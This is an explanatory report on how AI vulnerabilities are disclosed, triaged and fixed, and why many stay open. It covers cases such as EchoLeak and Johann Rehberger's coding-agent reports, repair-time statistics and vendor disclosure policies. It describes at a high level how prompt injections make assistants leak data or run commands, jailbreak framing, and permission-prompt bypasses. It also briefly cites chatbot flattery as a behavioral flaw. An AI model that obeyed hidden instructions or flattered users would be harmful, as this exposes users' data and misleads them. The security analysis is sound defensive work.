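# Why known vulnerabilities in AI models go unfixed, and what speeds their repair

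## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model, and how its repair is timed

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system break a security or safety rule. In AI, the word covers weaknesses in a model itself, such as a chatbot giving dangerous help it should refuse, and weaknesses in products built on models, such as office assistants and coding agents. Security firms, academics and ordinary users find many of these weaknesses and report them to the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the affected system. Some reports lead to a repair within weeks, others stay open for months, and some never lead to a repair. The measured repair time depends partly on the kind of flaw and partly on which events are chosen as the start and end points.

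### One report and its stages

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. They named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot, which scans the user's mail in the background, would read the email, follow the instructions and pull out internal data without the employee clicking anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the repair, mostly from the account of Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder.

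The report went to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates all reports about the company's products. There it entered triage, the first check of whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. Triage includes a severity score, which vendors use to decide what to fix first. Microsoft published a score of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") for EchoLeak, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5 ("high"), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the flaw's catalogue entry.

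Microsoft was slow to assign the flaw to a team. Gruss said the type of attack was new, so it took time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft attempted a repair in April but discovered further security issues around the same flaw in May, so the work continued. Because Copilot runs as an online service, Microsoft could release the finished repair without customers having to install anything. Aim waited for the repair before publishing its research on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Gruss said five months was "on the (very) high side" for a problem of this sort.

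CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the same path in general terms. CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors deal with each other. Its phases run from discovery and reporting through validation, prioritization and remediation to public awareness and deployment. Late in the process, the person who reported the flaw is supposed to confirm that the fix works. Elsewhere, CERT/CC cautions that phases can come out of order or recur within one case, as repair did with EchoLeak.

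A report about Google's Gemini assistant has a date for nearly every step. On 16 April 2025 the security firm Tenable told Google that an attacker could use Gemini's browsing tool to extract a user's saved information and location. The timeline in Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* continues as follows:

- 17 April: Google confirms receipt and files the report as an "abuse risk".
- 5 June: Google sets the severity.
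- 12 June: Google pays Tenable a reward.
- 18 June: Google reports the flaw fixed.
- 19 June: Tenable tries the attack again and it fails.

The repair took 63 days, and Google did not set a severity until 50 of them had passed. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's engineers were already working on the repair during those 50 days. Research on ordinary software has the same problem. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) notes that resolution times include both waiting and active work, and that public issue trackers offer no direct way to separate the two.

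### Four kinds of flaw

People use "AI vulnerability" for problems that have little in common when it comes to repair.

The simplest kind of vulnerability is **a bug in the software around a model**. For dozens of versions, a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saved the model's answers in a file that other users of the same computer could read. Because the flaw was in the software rather than the model, Anthropic's programmers could correct the code as they would in any other program. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Claude Code* (2026), lists version 2.1.128 as the repaired one.

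**A prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, which the model then follows against its user's interest. EchoLeak is an example. It is not obvious who should fix one. Gruss traced the problem to agents that handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and thought it could be fixed either in the models or in the applications built on them. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) attributed the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. If so, an application's maker can help by removing one of the three, even if another company trained the model. Google did something like this with Gemini when it blocked the route by which browsing leaked data. Tenable's advisory does not suggest that Gemini stopped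 obeying hidden instructions. Willison had already seen this sort of attack in a dozen products, and in June 2026 The Next Web reported another data-theft flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which its finders called SearchLeak.

In **a jailbreak**, the user is the attacker. Suppose a user presents a request for help with a dangerous pathogen as a scene in a novel, and the model supplies instructions that its safeguards should have made it refuse. The model's developer can retrain it or add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. A company that rents access to the model can add its own filter but cannot change the model itself. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it cannot repair the copies that other people already hold.

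**A behavioral flaw** needs no attacker. For example, a chatbot may praise a user's weak business plan because training has made it prone to flattery. Changing that tendency is mostly the developer's job, but the developer may not know how to do it without causing another problem.

The borders between these kinds are not settled. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. It counts universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, as security vulnerabilities, and most other weaknesses in safeguards as behavioral flaws. It also reserves the term "security vulnerability" for problems that have a specific and feasible technical fix. That is a reasonable test for deciding whether to warn a developer in advance, since a warning is of little use if the developer has no remedy. But using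 it to measure repair would be misleading, because it would exclude the flaws that nobody knows how to fix and make repair look faster than it is.

Vendors also group attacks with other kinds of failure. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, collected 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from those policies. They included prompt injection (14 mentions) and jailbreaks (11), but also harmful or insecure outputs (22) and hallucinations (7), which often involve no attacker. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "flaw" for anything that allows a violation of a stated or implied safety or security policy, with or without malicious intent.

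The label affects where a report is sent. Google, for example, directs reports of forbidden content to separate channels. Establishing whose flaw it is may also take some work. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that one model reaches users through many versions and products, including those of other companies, and that they need to know the model, the version, the means of access and the location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

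### Disclosure, catalogue and bounty

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first and the public later. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes it as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the affected parties share it, and then disclosing the flaw and its mitigations. The finder usually publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. In ordinary software, the vendor commonly gets 90 days, according to *SoK*, a survey of AI's effects on vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

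The CVE catalogue lists each disclosed software vulnerability with a public identifier, a short description, the affected product and usually a severity score. The dates in a CVE record are a poor measure of how long a repair took. Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's identifier, CVE-2025-32711, on 9 April 2025, about three months after Aim's report, and published the record on 11 June. Timing the case from those two dates would give nine weeks instead of five months.

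A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. A company may pay before it fixes the flaw. Google paid Tenable six days before it fixed the Gemini flaw, and in a later case it paid 50 days before taking any visible step. A company may also pay without publishing the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that the three companies paid for flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about them.

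### Three measures of speed

**Time to fix** is the number of days from the report to the release of a repair. **Share fixed** is the proportion of all reports with a repair released by a stated date or within a stated number of days. **Time to deployment** is the time from the release until the repair is in place on the affected machines. Because machines update at different times, researchers often state how long a repair takes to reach a certain percentage of them. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for ordinary client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. For a hosted service such as Copilot, release and deployment happen at nearly the same time. A coding agent on someone's laptop is more like ordinary software, since the repair has no effect until the new version is installed.

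Both the start and end dates used to time a repair can cause problems. Many studies don't have the date a flaw was reported, so they count from another event. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,500 vulnerabilities in npm, a large public library of JavaScript packages. The median time to a fix was 4 years and 11 months counted from the first release that contained the flaw, but minus 19 days counted from the flaw's publication, because most fixes came out before the announcement. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how fast a maintainer (a person who looks after such a project, often unpaid) responded to a report.

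The time to fix also depends on what counts as a repair. In December 2025 Tenable reported that the Gemini assistant in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could expose one customer's data to another. Google rated the report S1 in severity within a week and planned a fix for early March. On 18 March 2026, 92 days after the report, Google told Tenable that it had added a warning for users. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) lists that warning as the solution. A warning is a mitigation, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing its cause. A root-cause fix removes the cause, so variants of the attack fail as well. The time to fix was 92 days if mitigations count, but the case was still open when Tenable published if only root-cause fixes do.

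Some advisories give no release date for the fix. OpenAI received a report of a flaw in its coding agent Codex on 2 June 2026, and the flaw became public on 10 September, 100 days later. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) records that OpenAI issued an update but doesn't give the date, so 100 days is an upper limit on the repair time.

### Why the median of fixed cases misleads

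Suppose a vendor receives ten reports on the same day. It fixes four of them, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other six are still open on day 100.

The median of the four fixed cases is 25 days, halfway between 20 and 30, but the median of all ten is more than 100 days. It lies between the fifth and sixth reports in order of waiting time, and both have already waited 100 days without a fix. Nobody can yet say how much more than 100 days the median will be. By day 100, 40% of the reports had been fixed. A vendor could truthfully publish the 25-day median for fixed cases, and a reader would probably take it to mean that a typical report waits less than a month.

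Treating the six open cases as if they had ended on day 100 would give a median of exactly 100 days, which is still too low. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026), a statistics paper on a different subject, describes how dropping unfinished cases discards the time they are known to have lasted, and how treating them as finished understates how long cases last.

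Survival analysis, a family of methods for estimating the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, avoids both, because it allows for cases in which the event has not yet happened. An open report counts as unfixed for each day it is under observation, then leaves the calculation without counting as fixed. In the most common version, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the analyst calculates, for each day on which a repair came out, the fraction of reports still under observation that stayed open that day, and multiplies these fractions together.

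| Day | Open just before | Fixed that day | Fraction staying open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |

The estimate then stays at 60% until day 100. The median is the day it first drops to 50%, which has not happened.

With ten reports of equal age, simple counting gives the same answer. The method becomes useful when reports arrive at different times. If one of the six open reports is only 25 days old, it counts on days 10 and 20 but is dropped before day 30, because nobody knows yet whether it will be fixed by then. The last two fractions become 6/7 and 5/6, and the estimated share still open after day 40 is about 57%. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) treats unfixed flaws in the Linux operating system this way, and Robinson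 and colleagues do the same for npm.

The method assumes that reports which leave the calculation early have the same prospects of repair as those that stay. It also cannot account for a vendor's private decision never to fix something. If more than half of a vendor's reports are never fixed, there is no median repair time, and the share fixed is more informative.

Median repair times calculated only from fixed cases are especially misleading for recent months. A report that arrived four weeks ago can be counted only if it was fixed within four weeks, so the newest medians tend to look like an improvement. Lbath and colleagues calculate their medians from fixed cases but separately give the share of reports fixed, which was 5% for one large batch.

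### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

AI found the bugs in that batch, but they were in other people's ordinary software, and a programmer could fix them with a conventional patch. In the EchoLeak case, by contrast, people found a flaw in an AI product. News coverage often calls both "AI vulnerabilities".

Evidence about ordinary software still matters for AI systems, mainly because there is much more of it. Lbath and colleagues used more than 300,000 CVE records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. For AI systems, much of the public evidence on timing comes from single cases like those above, and Longpre and colleagues found little sign that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

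Evidence from ordinary software applies better to some kinds of AI flaws than to others. It should apply well to bugs in the software around a model, since repairing them is the same sort of work. Prompt injections and jailbreaks pass through similar stages of triage, scoring and assignment, so findings about queues, staffing and deadlines probably apply to them until repair begins. The repair itself is less comparable. A programmer can usually identify the faulty lines and test the correction, while a developer who retrains a model against one jailbreak may find that a reworded version still works. The evidence applies least well to behavioral flaws, because it is often unclear what would count as a finished repair.

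## How long fixes take and how many reports stay open

### Ordinary software

The longest public record of repair times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a program of the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of software flaws from independent researchers and passes them to the vendors. It gives each vendor 120 days to release a fix, and it publishes the dates of the report and the release. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, drawn from every quarter. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in each year from 2016 to 2026.

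That pace held even though the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 records from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues suggest that vendors may have handled the extra findings without slowing down. The median time to fix in the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

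Developers of Chrome, Google's browser, have become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system with the discovery, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may concern more severe flaws or come with better evidence, so the shorter times don't show that bugs found by AI are easier to fix. Most of the reports are also probably recent, since 2,290 CVE records credited AI between January and October 2026, against 268 in 2025. Medians that count only fixed cases make recent reports look quick, because the slow ones are still open.

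All of these medians cover only fixed cases. Elsewhere, Lbath and colleagues give fix rates from 5% to 94%, depending partly on how the reports reached the owner of the code. They also conclude that vendors have kept meeting the 120-day limit, but medians can't establish that, because in a year with a median of 119 days, nearly half of the fixed cases may have missed the limit. No advisory in the sample credits an AI system, so the Zero Day Initiative figures cannot show whether vendors handle AI-found bugs differently.

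A vulnerability can remain after a fix is released. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. They also cite the telecoms company Verizon, which reported that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

These figures are most useful to AI companies as a guide to bugs in the software around a model. They suggest that a commercial vendor working to a 120-day limit normally takes about three months to fix a bug, and that a well-staffed team can fix one in half that time.

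### The software on which AI runs

AI models also depend on ordinary software more directly. The code that trains or runs a model loads dozens of packages, ready-made components that other people maintain. A flaw in one package can expose every project that uses it.

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. They listed the 482 packages that the code loads, searched for them in the security firm Snyk's database, and found 890 vulnerabilities. For each one, they compared the day the flaw became public with the day the maintainers released the first version without it.

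Maintainers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before publication and 28% afterwards. The other 3.1% had no fix. For flaws fixed after publication, the median wait was 25 days, or 15 days for critical ones.

The 25 days can't be compared with the Zero Day Initiative's 96 to 119, because Liu and colleagues counted from publication rather than from a private report. Their figure measures how long users were exposed to a publicly known flaw. That exposure can matter a great deal. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the US government's cybersecurity agency listed as under attack within 90 days of their CVE record, and found that the median listing came 2 to 5 days after the record.

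The shorter wait for critical flaws suggests that maintainers prioritize them, but the differences by severity depend heavily on one project. About 156 of the 890 flaws were low-severity, and maintainers fixed 73.6% of these after publication, a much higher share than for the other flaws. Liu and colleagues attribute this to maintainers seeing these flaws as less of a threat. However, a single release of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, fixed 117 low-severity flaws. The paper's percentages imply that at least 76 of the roughly 250 fixes made after publication came from that release. A different release schedule at TensorFlow could have noticeably changed the overall median.

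The sample is also lopsided because three large projects with many contributors, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. Django and Ansible are general tools, for building websites and managing servers respectively. Packages with unfixed flaws tended to be less popular, with a median of about 13,000 "stars" from users of the code-hosting site GitHub, against about 63,000 for packages with fixed flaws. The averages may therefore understate the risk from a small package that only one or two models use.

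After a package has a fix, the model's maintainers still have to adopt it. Of the 33 model projects that listed which package versions they accept, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any code change that dealt with a vulnerability. When maintainers adopted a fixed package, half of the updates came within 11 days of its release, but that figure covers only the few projects that made such updates. Some of the other projects may be research code that nobody runs in a product, where an old package does less harm.

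### Rehberger's month of reports

There is no comparable sample for flaws in AI products. The closest is a series of reports by Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. He published one almost every day in August 2025, mostly about coding agents. He did this partly to draw attention to vendors that had not responded, according to the blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). Its *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, nearly all about prompt injection and none about jailbreaks.

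Rehberger (2025) gave some further dates and updates in a December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs*. The table combines these with the dates in his posts and covers seven products. "Open" means Rehberger knew of no fix when he published.

| Product (vendor) | What hidden instructions could do | Time to fix, or time open at publication | Response or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Leak data from a developer's computer | Fixed in 11 days | Rated high severity |
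| Amazon Q Developer (Amazon) | Run commands on a developer's computer | Fixed in 12 days | Public advisory almost three months later |
| Cursor (Cursor) | Leak data through an image address | Fixed in 29 days | Ready after 7 days, then held for the next major release |
| ChatGPT Codex (OpenAI) | Take over the agent's cloud machine | Open after 53 days | Closed on the first day as "Not Applicable" |
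| Jules (Google) | Steer the agent with text invisible to the user | Open after 81 days | Underlying model flaw accepted as valid in 2024; no reason for the delay |
| Devin (Cognition) | Take over the agent's machine and leak secrets | Open after 122 days | Receipt confirmed, then no answer |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Leak the user's chat history | Open after 9 to 10 months | No answer to questions about status |

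Three of the seven cases were fixed, in a median of 12 days. The other four were still open, and each had already been open longer than any of the fixed cases took. The seven cases together therefore had no median repair time yet.

The full series had a somewhat better record than these seven cases. Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot on 12 August, and Rehberger noted in the titles of two posts about the coding agent Amp that the flaw is fixed. Neither count measures the industry's success rate, because Rehberger chose the products, most of them were of one type, and he gave some vendors much longer than others before publishing.

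The quick repairs were fairly small changes to the software around the model. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, says it fixed Amazon Q by making the tool ask the user before running certain commands that it had previously run by itself. The model could still follow hidden instructions, but the user would have a chance to stop those commands. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* records that Cursor's developers solved their problem within a week, but users got the repair three weeks after that because it had to wait for a scheduled release.

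Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and thought that vendors had mostly left flaws open where fixing them would make the tool much less useful. This explanation fits Devin, which customers use for unattended programming work. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* recommends blocking outbound connections by default and making the user approve sensitive operations. Both measures would interrupt the work customers pay for.

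It fits the Codex flaw less well. That flaw depended on an optional list of websites the agent could contact, which included a domain where anyone can rent a server. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, Rehberger asked for a review of the list and finer-grained entries. Those changes would have made the agent somewhat less convenient but left it intact. OpenAI warned users about internet access and kept it off by default, which may explain why the company did not regard the report as a vulnerability.

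The need to keep the product useful also doesn't easily explain the ChatGPT leak. ChatGPT checked web addresses against a list of trusted ones before loading images from them. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker could set up a storage account at one of the trusted addresses. Few users would have noticed if OpenAI had taken that address off the list.

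That leak had a long history, which Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* sets out up to 2024:

- April 2023: Rehberger reports that ChatGPT can leak data through images.
- December 2023: OpenAI introduces the check on addresses, but only in the web version.
- September 2024: OpenAI fixes the flaw in a new version of its app.
- October 2024: Rehberger reports ways around the check.
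- August 2025: At least one of them still works, and he publishes.

The first repair took eight months and the repair of the app took 17 months, but more than two years after the first report an attacker could still get data out by the same basic route. Each of these is a defensible answer to how long the fix took. OpenAI would look faster in a dataset that logged the October 2024 report as a new flaw than in one that treated it as the old flaw coming back.

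### What happened afterwards

Rehberger reported that by December 2025 OpenAI had closed the route he had used to leak ChatGPT histories. He mentions no fix for Codex or Devin in his slides.

Google had still not dealt with invisible text in its Gemini models, on which Jules runs, though Rehberger had first reported the problem on 22 February 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google accepted it as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Models at the time were not very good at reading such text, but later ones followed it much more often, so the flaw became more dangerous while the report remained open. It also spread, since any product built on Gemini could inherit it.

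One of those products was Antigravity, a programming tool that Google released in November 2025. Google built it on code licensed from a competitor, Windsurf, for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, and he found many of the same ones in Google's version, as he described in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. After researchers began to complain, Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes. Rehberger thought the fixes were technically fairly simple.

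At Windsurf, at least, several independent reports of similar problems did not lead to a quick repair. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, reported on 1 August 2025 that hidden instructions could make the tool send out a user's secrets. It followed up two weeks later, got no reply, and published after 77 days. Tenable (2025) proposed on 5 September that Windsurf should require the user's approval before the agent opened a web address. According to its timeline, it asked for news twice more in October and got no reply. Rehberger had already found that the feature Tenable wanted to restrict could leak data.

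Two vendors listed in the table with quick repairs later received more reports, with very different results. On 20 April 2026 the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in Amazon Q that let an attacker run code through a project's settings files, which was closer to an ordinary software bug than to a prompt injection. Amazon released a first fix on 12 May, after 22 days, and published the details on 26 June, according to the dates in Rankiteo's *Amazon Q Vulnerability Let Attackers Execute Code and Access Sensitive Cloud Environments*.

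Cursor did much worse with a flaw in its editor's ordinary code, which the security company Mindgard reported on 15 December 2025. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a lost report, a dispute over whether the flaw was in scope, and then months without any sign of work on a repair. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* adds that Cursor did not answer requests for updates in February, March and April, while it kept releasing new versions. Mindgard publicly disclosed the flaw in July 2026, more than six months after reporting it.

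A year earlier the same vendor had repaired a prompt injection flaw in 29 days, and Rehberger had thanked it for its promptness. So the kind of flaw is a poor guide to how long any single fix will take. A conventional patch could have fixed Mindgard's bug, but the report seems never to have reached a programmer who was free to write it.

### Why there are no figures for models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public dataset of how long jailbreaks and prompt injections keep working after someone reports them. The cases above give a rough range for prompt injections in coding agents, but not even a rough range is available for jailbreaks.

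Fix times and the number of open reports are hard to measure, partly because the reports are private. Only the vendor knows how many it received, when they arrived and how many it rejected. The public hears of a case when the finder writes about it. Finders have reasons to write about both impressive repairs and infuriating delays, so the ordinary cases in between are probably underreported.

The finder often cannot see much of a fix's progress either. While the Gemini browsing flaw was open in 2025, Tenable asked Google for updates in early May and again in late May, and both times Google replied that there were none. On 17 June, the day before it reported the fix, Google first mentioned that the product team was working on mitigations.

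A second obstacle is the lack of identifiers. The CVE catalogue covers at least some flaws in the software around a model. OODA Loop's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an ‘IDEsaster’* summarizes a six-month investigation that found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, at least 24 of which received CVE identifiers. But coverage depends on the vendor. Microsoft issued an identifier for the Copilot flaw it fixed in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* points out that Amazon did not issue one for a flaw in Amazon Q with the same impact, so a search of the catalogue for 2025 repairs would have missed Amazon's. Amazon did issue identifiers for the two flaws in its 2026 bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*.

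Jailbreaks are even harder to catalogue. A CVE record normally names the affected versions of a product, but a company may change a hosted model without giving users a new version number. It is also unclear when two jailbreaks are the same. If a developer blocks one wording and a user finds another that works, a cataloguer has to decide whether to keep the old entry open or start a new one.

The third obstacle is that vendors can change hosted services without telling anyone. Shortly before publishing the ChatGPT leak, Rehberger noticed that the app no longer revealed the results of its address check. He inferred that OpenAI was changing something, but got no answer when he asked. The leak was closed by December 2025. Going by the public record, the repair could have come at any time since August, so it took between nine and 14 months.

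A vendor may also fix a flaw by returning to an earlier model. In April 2025 Tenable (2025) reported that Gemini could be made to reveal a user's saved data through links in its answers. As part of its fix, Google withdrew the vulnerable model and restored an earlier one. Customers had nothing to install, and without Tenable's advisory they would have had little reason to connect the change with a security flaw.

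Advisories can go out of date. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory and lists the flaw as unpatched. If OpenAI has since fixed it without announcing it, a researcher who relied on the advisory would still count it as open.

Researchers could estimate some fix times by trying a fixed set of reported attacks against the live service every week and noting when each one stops working. They would need the original report dates from the finders, and they would need to run each attack many times, because the same attack may fail on one attempt and work on the next. They would also have to decide how low an attack's success rate must fall before the vulnerability counts as fixed. An attack that falls from working nine times in ten to one time in ten is much less useful, but a patient attacker can still use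 it.

Such tests would have to continue after an attack seemed to fail. Gemini's weakness to invisible text was minor in early 2024 and serious by 2025, although Google had not added a new flaw in the usual sense. A weekly test might well have recorded it as nearly harmless for a year, then as open again when a more capable model arrived.

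## Whether a report is accepted at all

When Rehberger reported the flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, OpenAI closed the report on the first day as "Not Applicable". A rejected report gets no severity score and no engineer, so the flaw never enters the repair queue. The vendor may also leave the flaw out of its repair times. A company that accepts only reports of flaws it knows how to fix can therefore appear to fix flaws faster than one that accepts every report.

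Some vendors have no address for reports. Others have one but exclude the kind of flaw being reported, or attach legal terms that put researchers off.

### What vendors' policies cover

The first systematic study of how these policies treat AI flaws is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They identified 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, search engines and the vendors' websites for disclosure policies, and found 168 documents. For vendors whose policies mentioned AI, they also retrieved archived versions to see how the rules had changed.

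Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Companies that develop AI models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of sellers of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

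| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from very few policies. The 27% for jailbreaking represents three of 11 mentions, and roughly 250 of the 264 vendors say nothing about prompt injection.

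Policies were most likely to accept flaws that they defined by the result, such as one customer reaching another's data. They more often excluded flaws defined by the technique or by what the model says. The wording of a report may therefore affect whether it is accepted. EchoLeak, for instance, was both a prompt injection and unauthorized access to a company's data, and a finder would probably do better to describe the data access first. Someone reporting a jailbreak doesn't have that option, because the only result is an answer that the model should have refused to give.

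Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws:

- **No demonstrated impact** (8 vendors). The software company Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- **Expected behavior** (7 vendors). The travel site Skyscanner regards some problems as acceptable in a language model.
- **Not reproducible** (5 vendors). Meta excludes problems that do not recur consistently.
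- **Low risk** (4 vendors). GitHub accepts some risk in exchange for a more usable product.
- **No possible patch** (2 vendors). OpenAI wrote that such issues cannot "be fixed directly".

Reproducibility is an awkward test for language models because they can respond differently to the same input. In OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, a prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). A malicious email that works 30% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to ten people would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The threshold saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some attacks that would work in practice.

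### Three approaches to AI reports

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three groups.

The 46 **proactive** vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain their rules in detail and mostly encourage reports. Another 29 only add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The other eight keep AI flaws out of their main program but offer a separate, unpaid route, such as a safety mailbox.

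The 115 **silent** vendors have a reporting channel but do not mention AI in their policies. Of these, 49 take reports through a bounty platform whose form includes categories for language-model flaws, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

Of the 103 **restrictive** vendors, 96 have no channel for reports and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the digital bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

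A vendor's group is a weak predictor of how it will handle a given report. Cursor's policy doesn't mention AI, yet the company fixed Rehberger's prompt injection in 29 days. Google is among the most encouraging vendors but excludes jailbreaks from its bounty.

The policies also change quickly. Archived versions of 46 vendors' policies show 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of them to what was in scope. The study classed OpenAI as a vendor with only a separate, unpaid route for AI issues, but OpenAI's new bounty covers prompt injection.

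A vendor's policy may accept reports of a flaw without stating when the finder will get a reply. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. These figures imply that at most about a quarter of the 264 vendors had published such a commitment. The commitments ranged from a fixed limit, such as 90 days, to a reply "as soon as possible".

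Vendors can acknowledge a report quickly without fixing the flaw quickly. In its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix. Cognition confirmed receipt of Rehberger's report about Devin, then stopped responding for the rest of the 122 days before he published. It is still an open question whether vendors with broader policies fix more flaws or fix them sooner, and Piao and colleagues leave it to future research.

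Vendors can also close an eligible report because they already know about the problem. According to its policy, Anthropic is working on a broad fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, which asks the user before the agent runs a command. Until the fix is ready, the company will probably close new reports that the fix would cover as duplicates. If the fix works, this is more efficient than patching each bypass separately, but the finder has to trust Anthropic to eventually repair the flaw after closing the report.

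### What reporting forms ask

Even an eligible report can be hard to act on if the form does not collect the right information. To design a better form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Two were OpenAI's, one was Anthropic's, one was Google's, and the rest came from incident databases, government agencies and coordinators such as CERT/CC. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

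The forms differed in length. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, four of them required, while a form from MITRE, the nonprofit behind the CVE catalogue, had 53, with 15 required. Researchers wanted short forms and warned that long ones would discourage reports. The people who receive reports wanted more detail so that they could reproduce the flaw and send it to the right team.

Recipients wanted to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it, and whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. They called publication status critical for deciding what to handle first, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included a question about it. Several developers also wanted a more reliable way to identify the session in which the flaw appeared, which would help them find it in their logs.

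Some reports are never submitted. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Few gave any guidance on reporting flaws that involve child sexual abuse material, where possessing the evidence may itself be a crime.

### Flaws shared by several models

Universal jailbreaks often work on models from more than one company. A finder who wants all the models fixed has to locate each company's reporting channel, work out whether the flaw is in scope there, and describe it again under different categories. Anthropic (2026) asked finders of shared flaws to send a separate report to each affected organization, in a disclosure program it closed in May.

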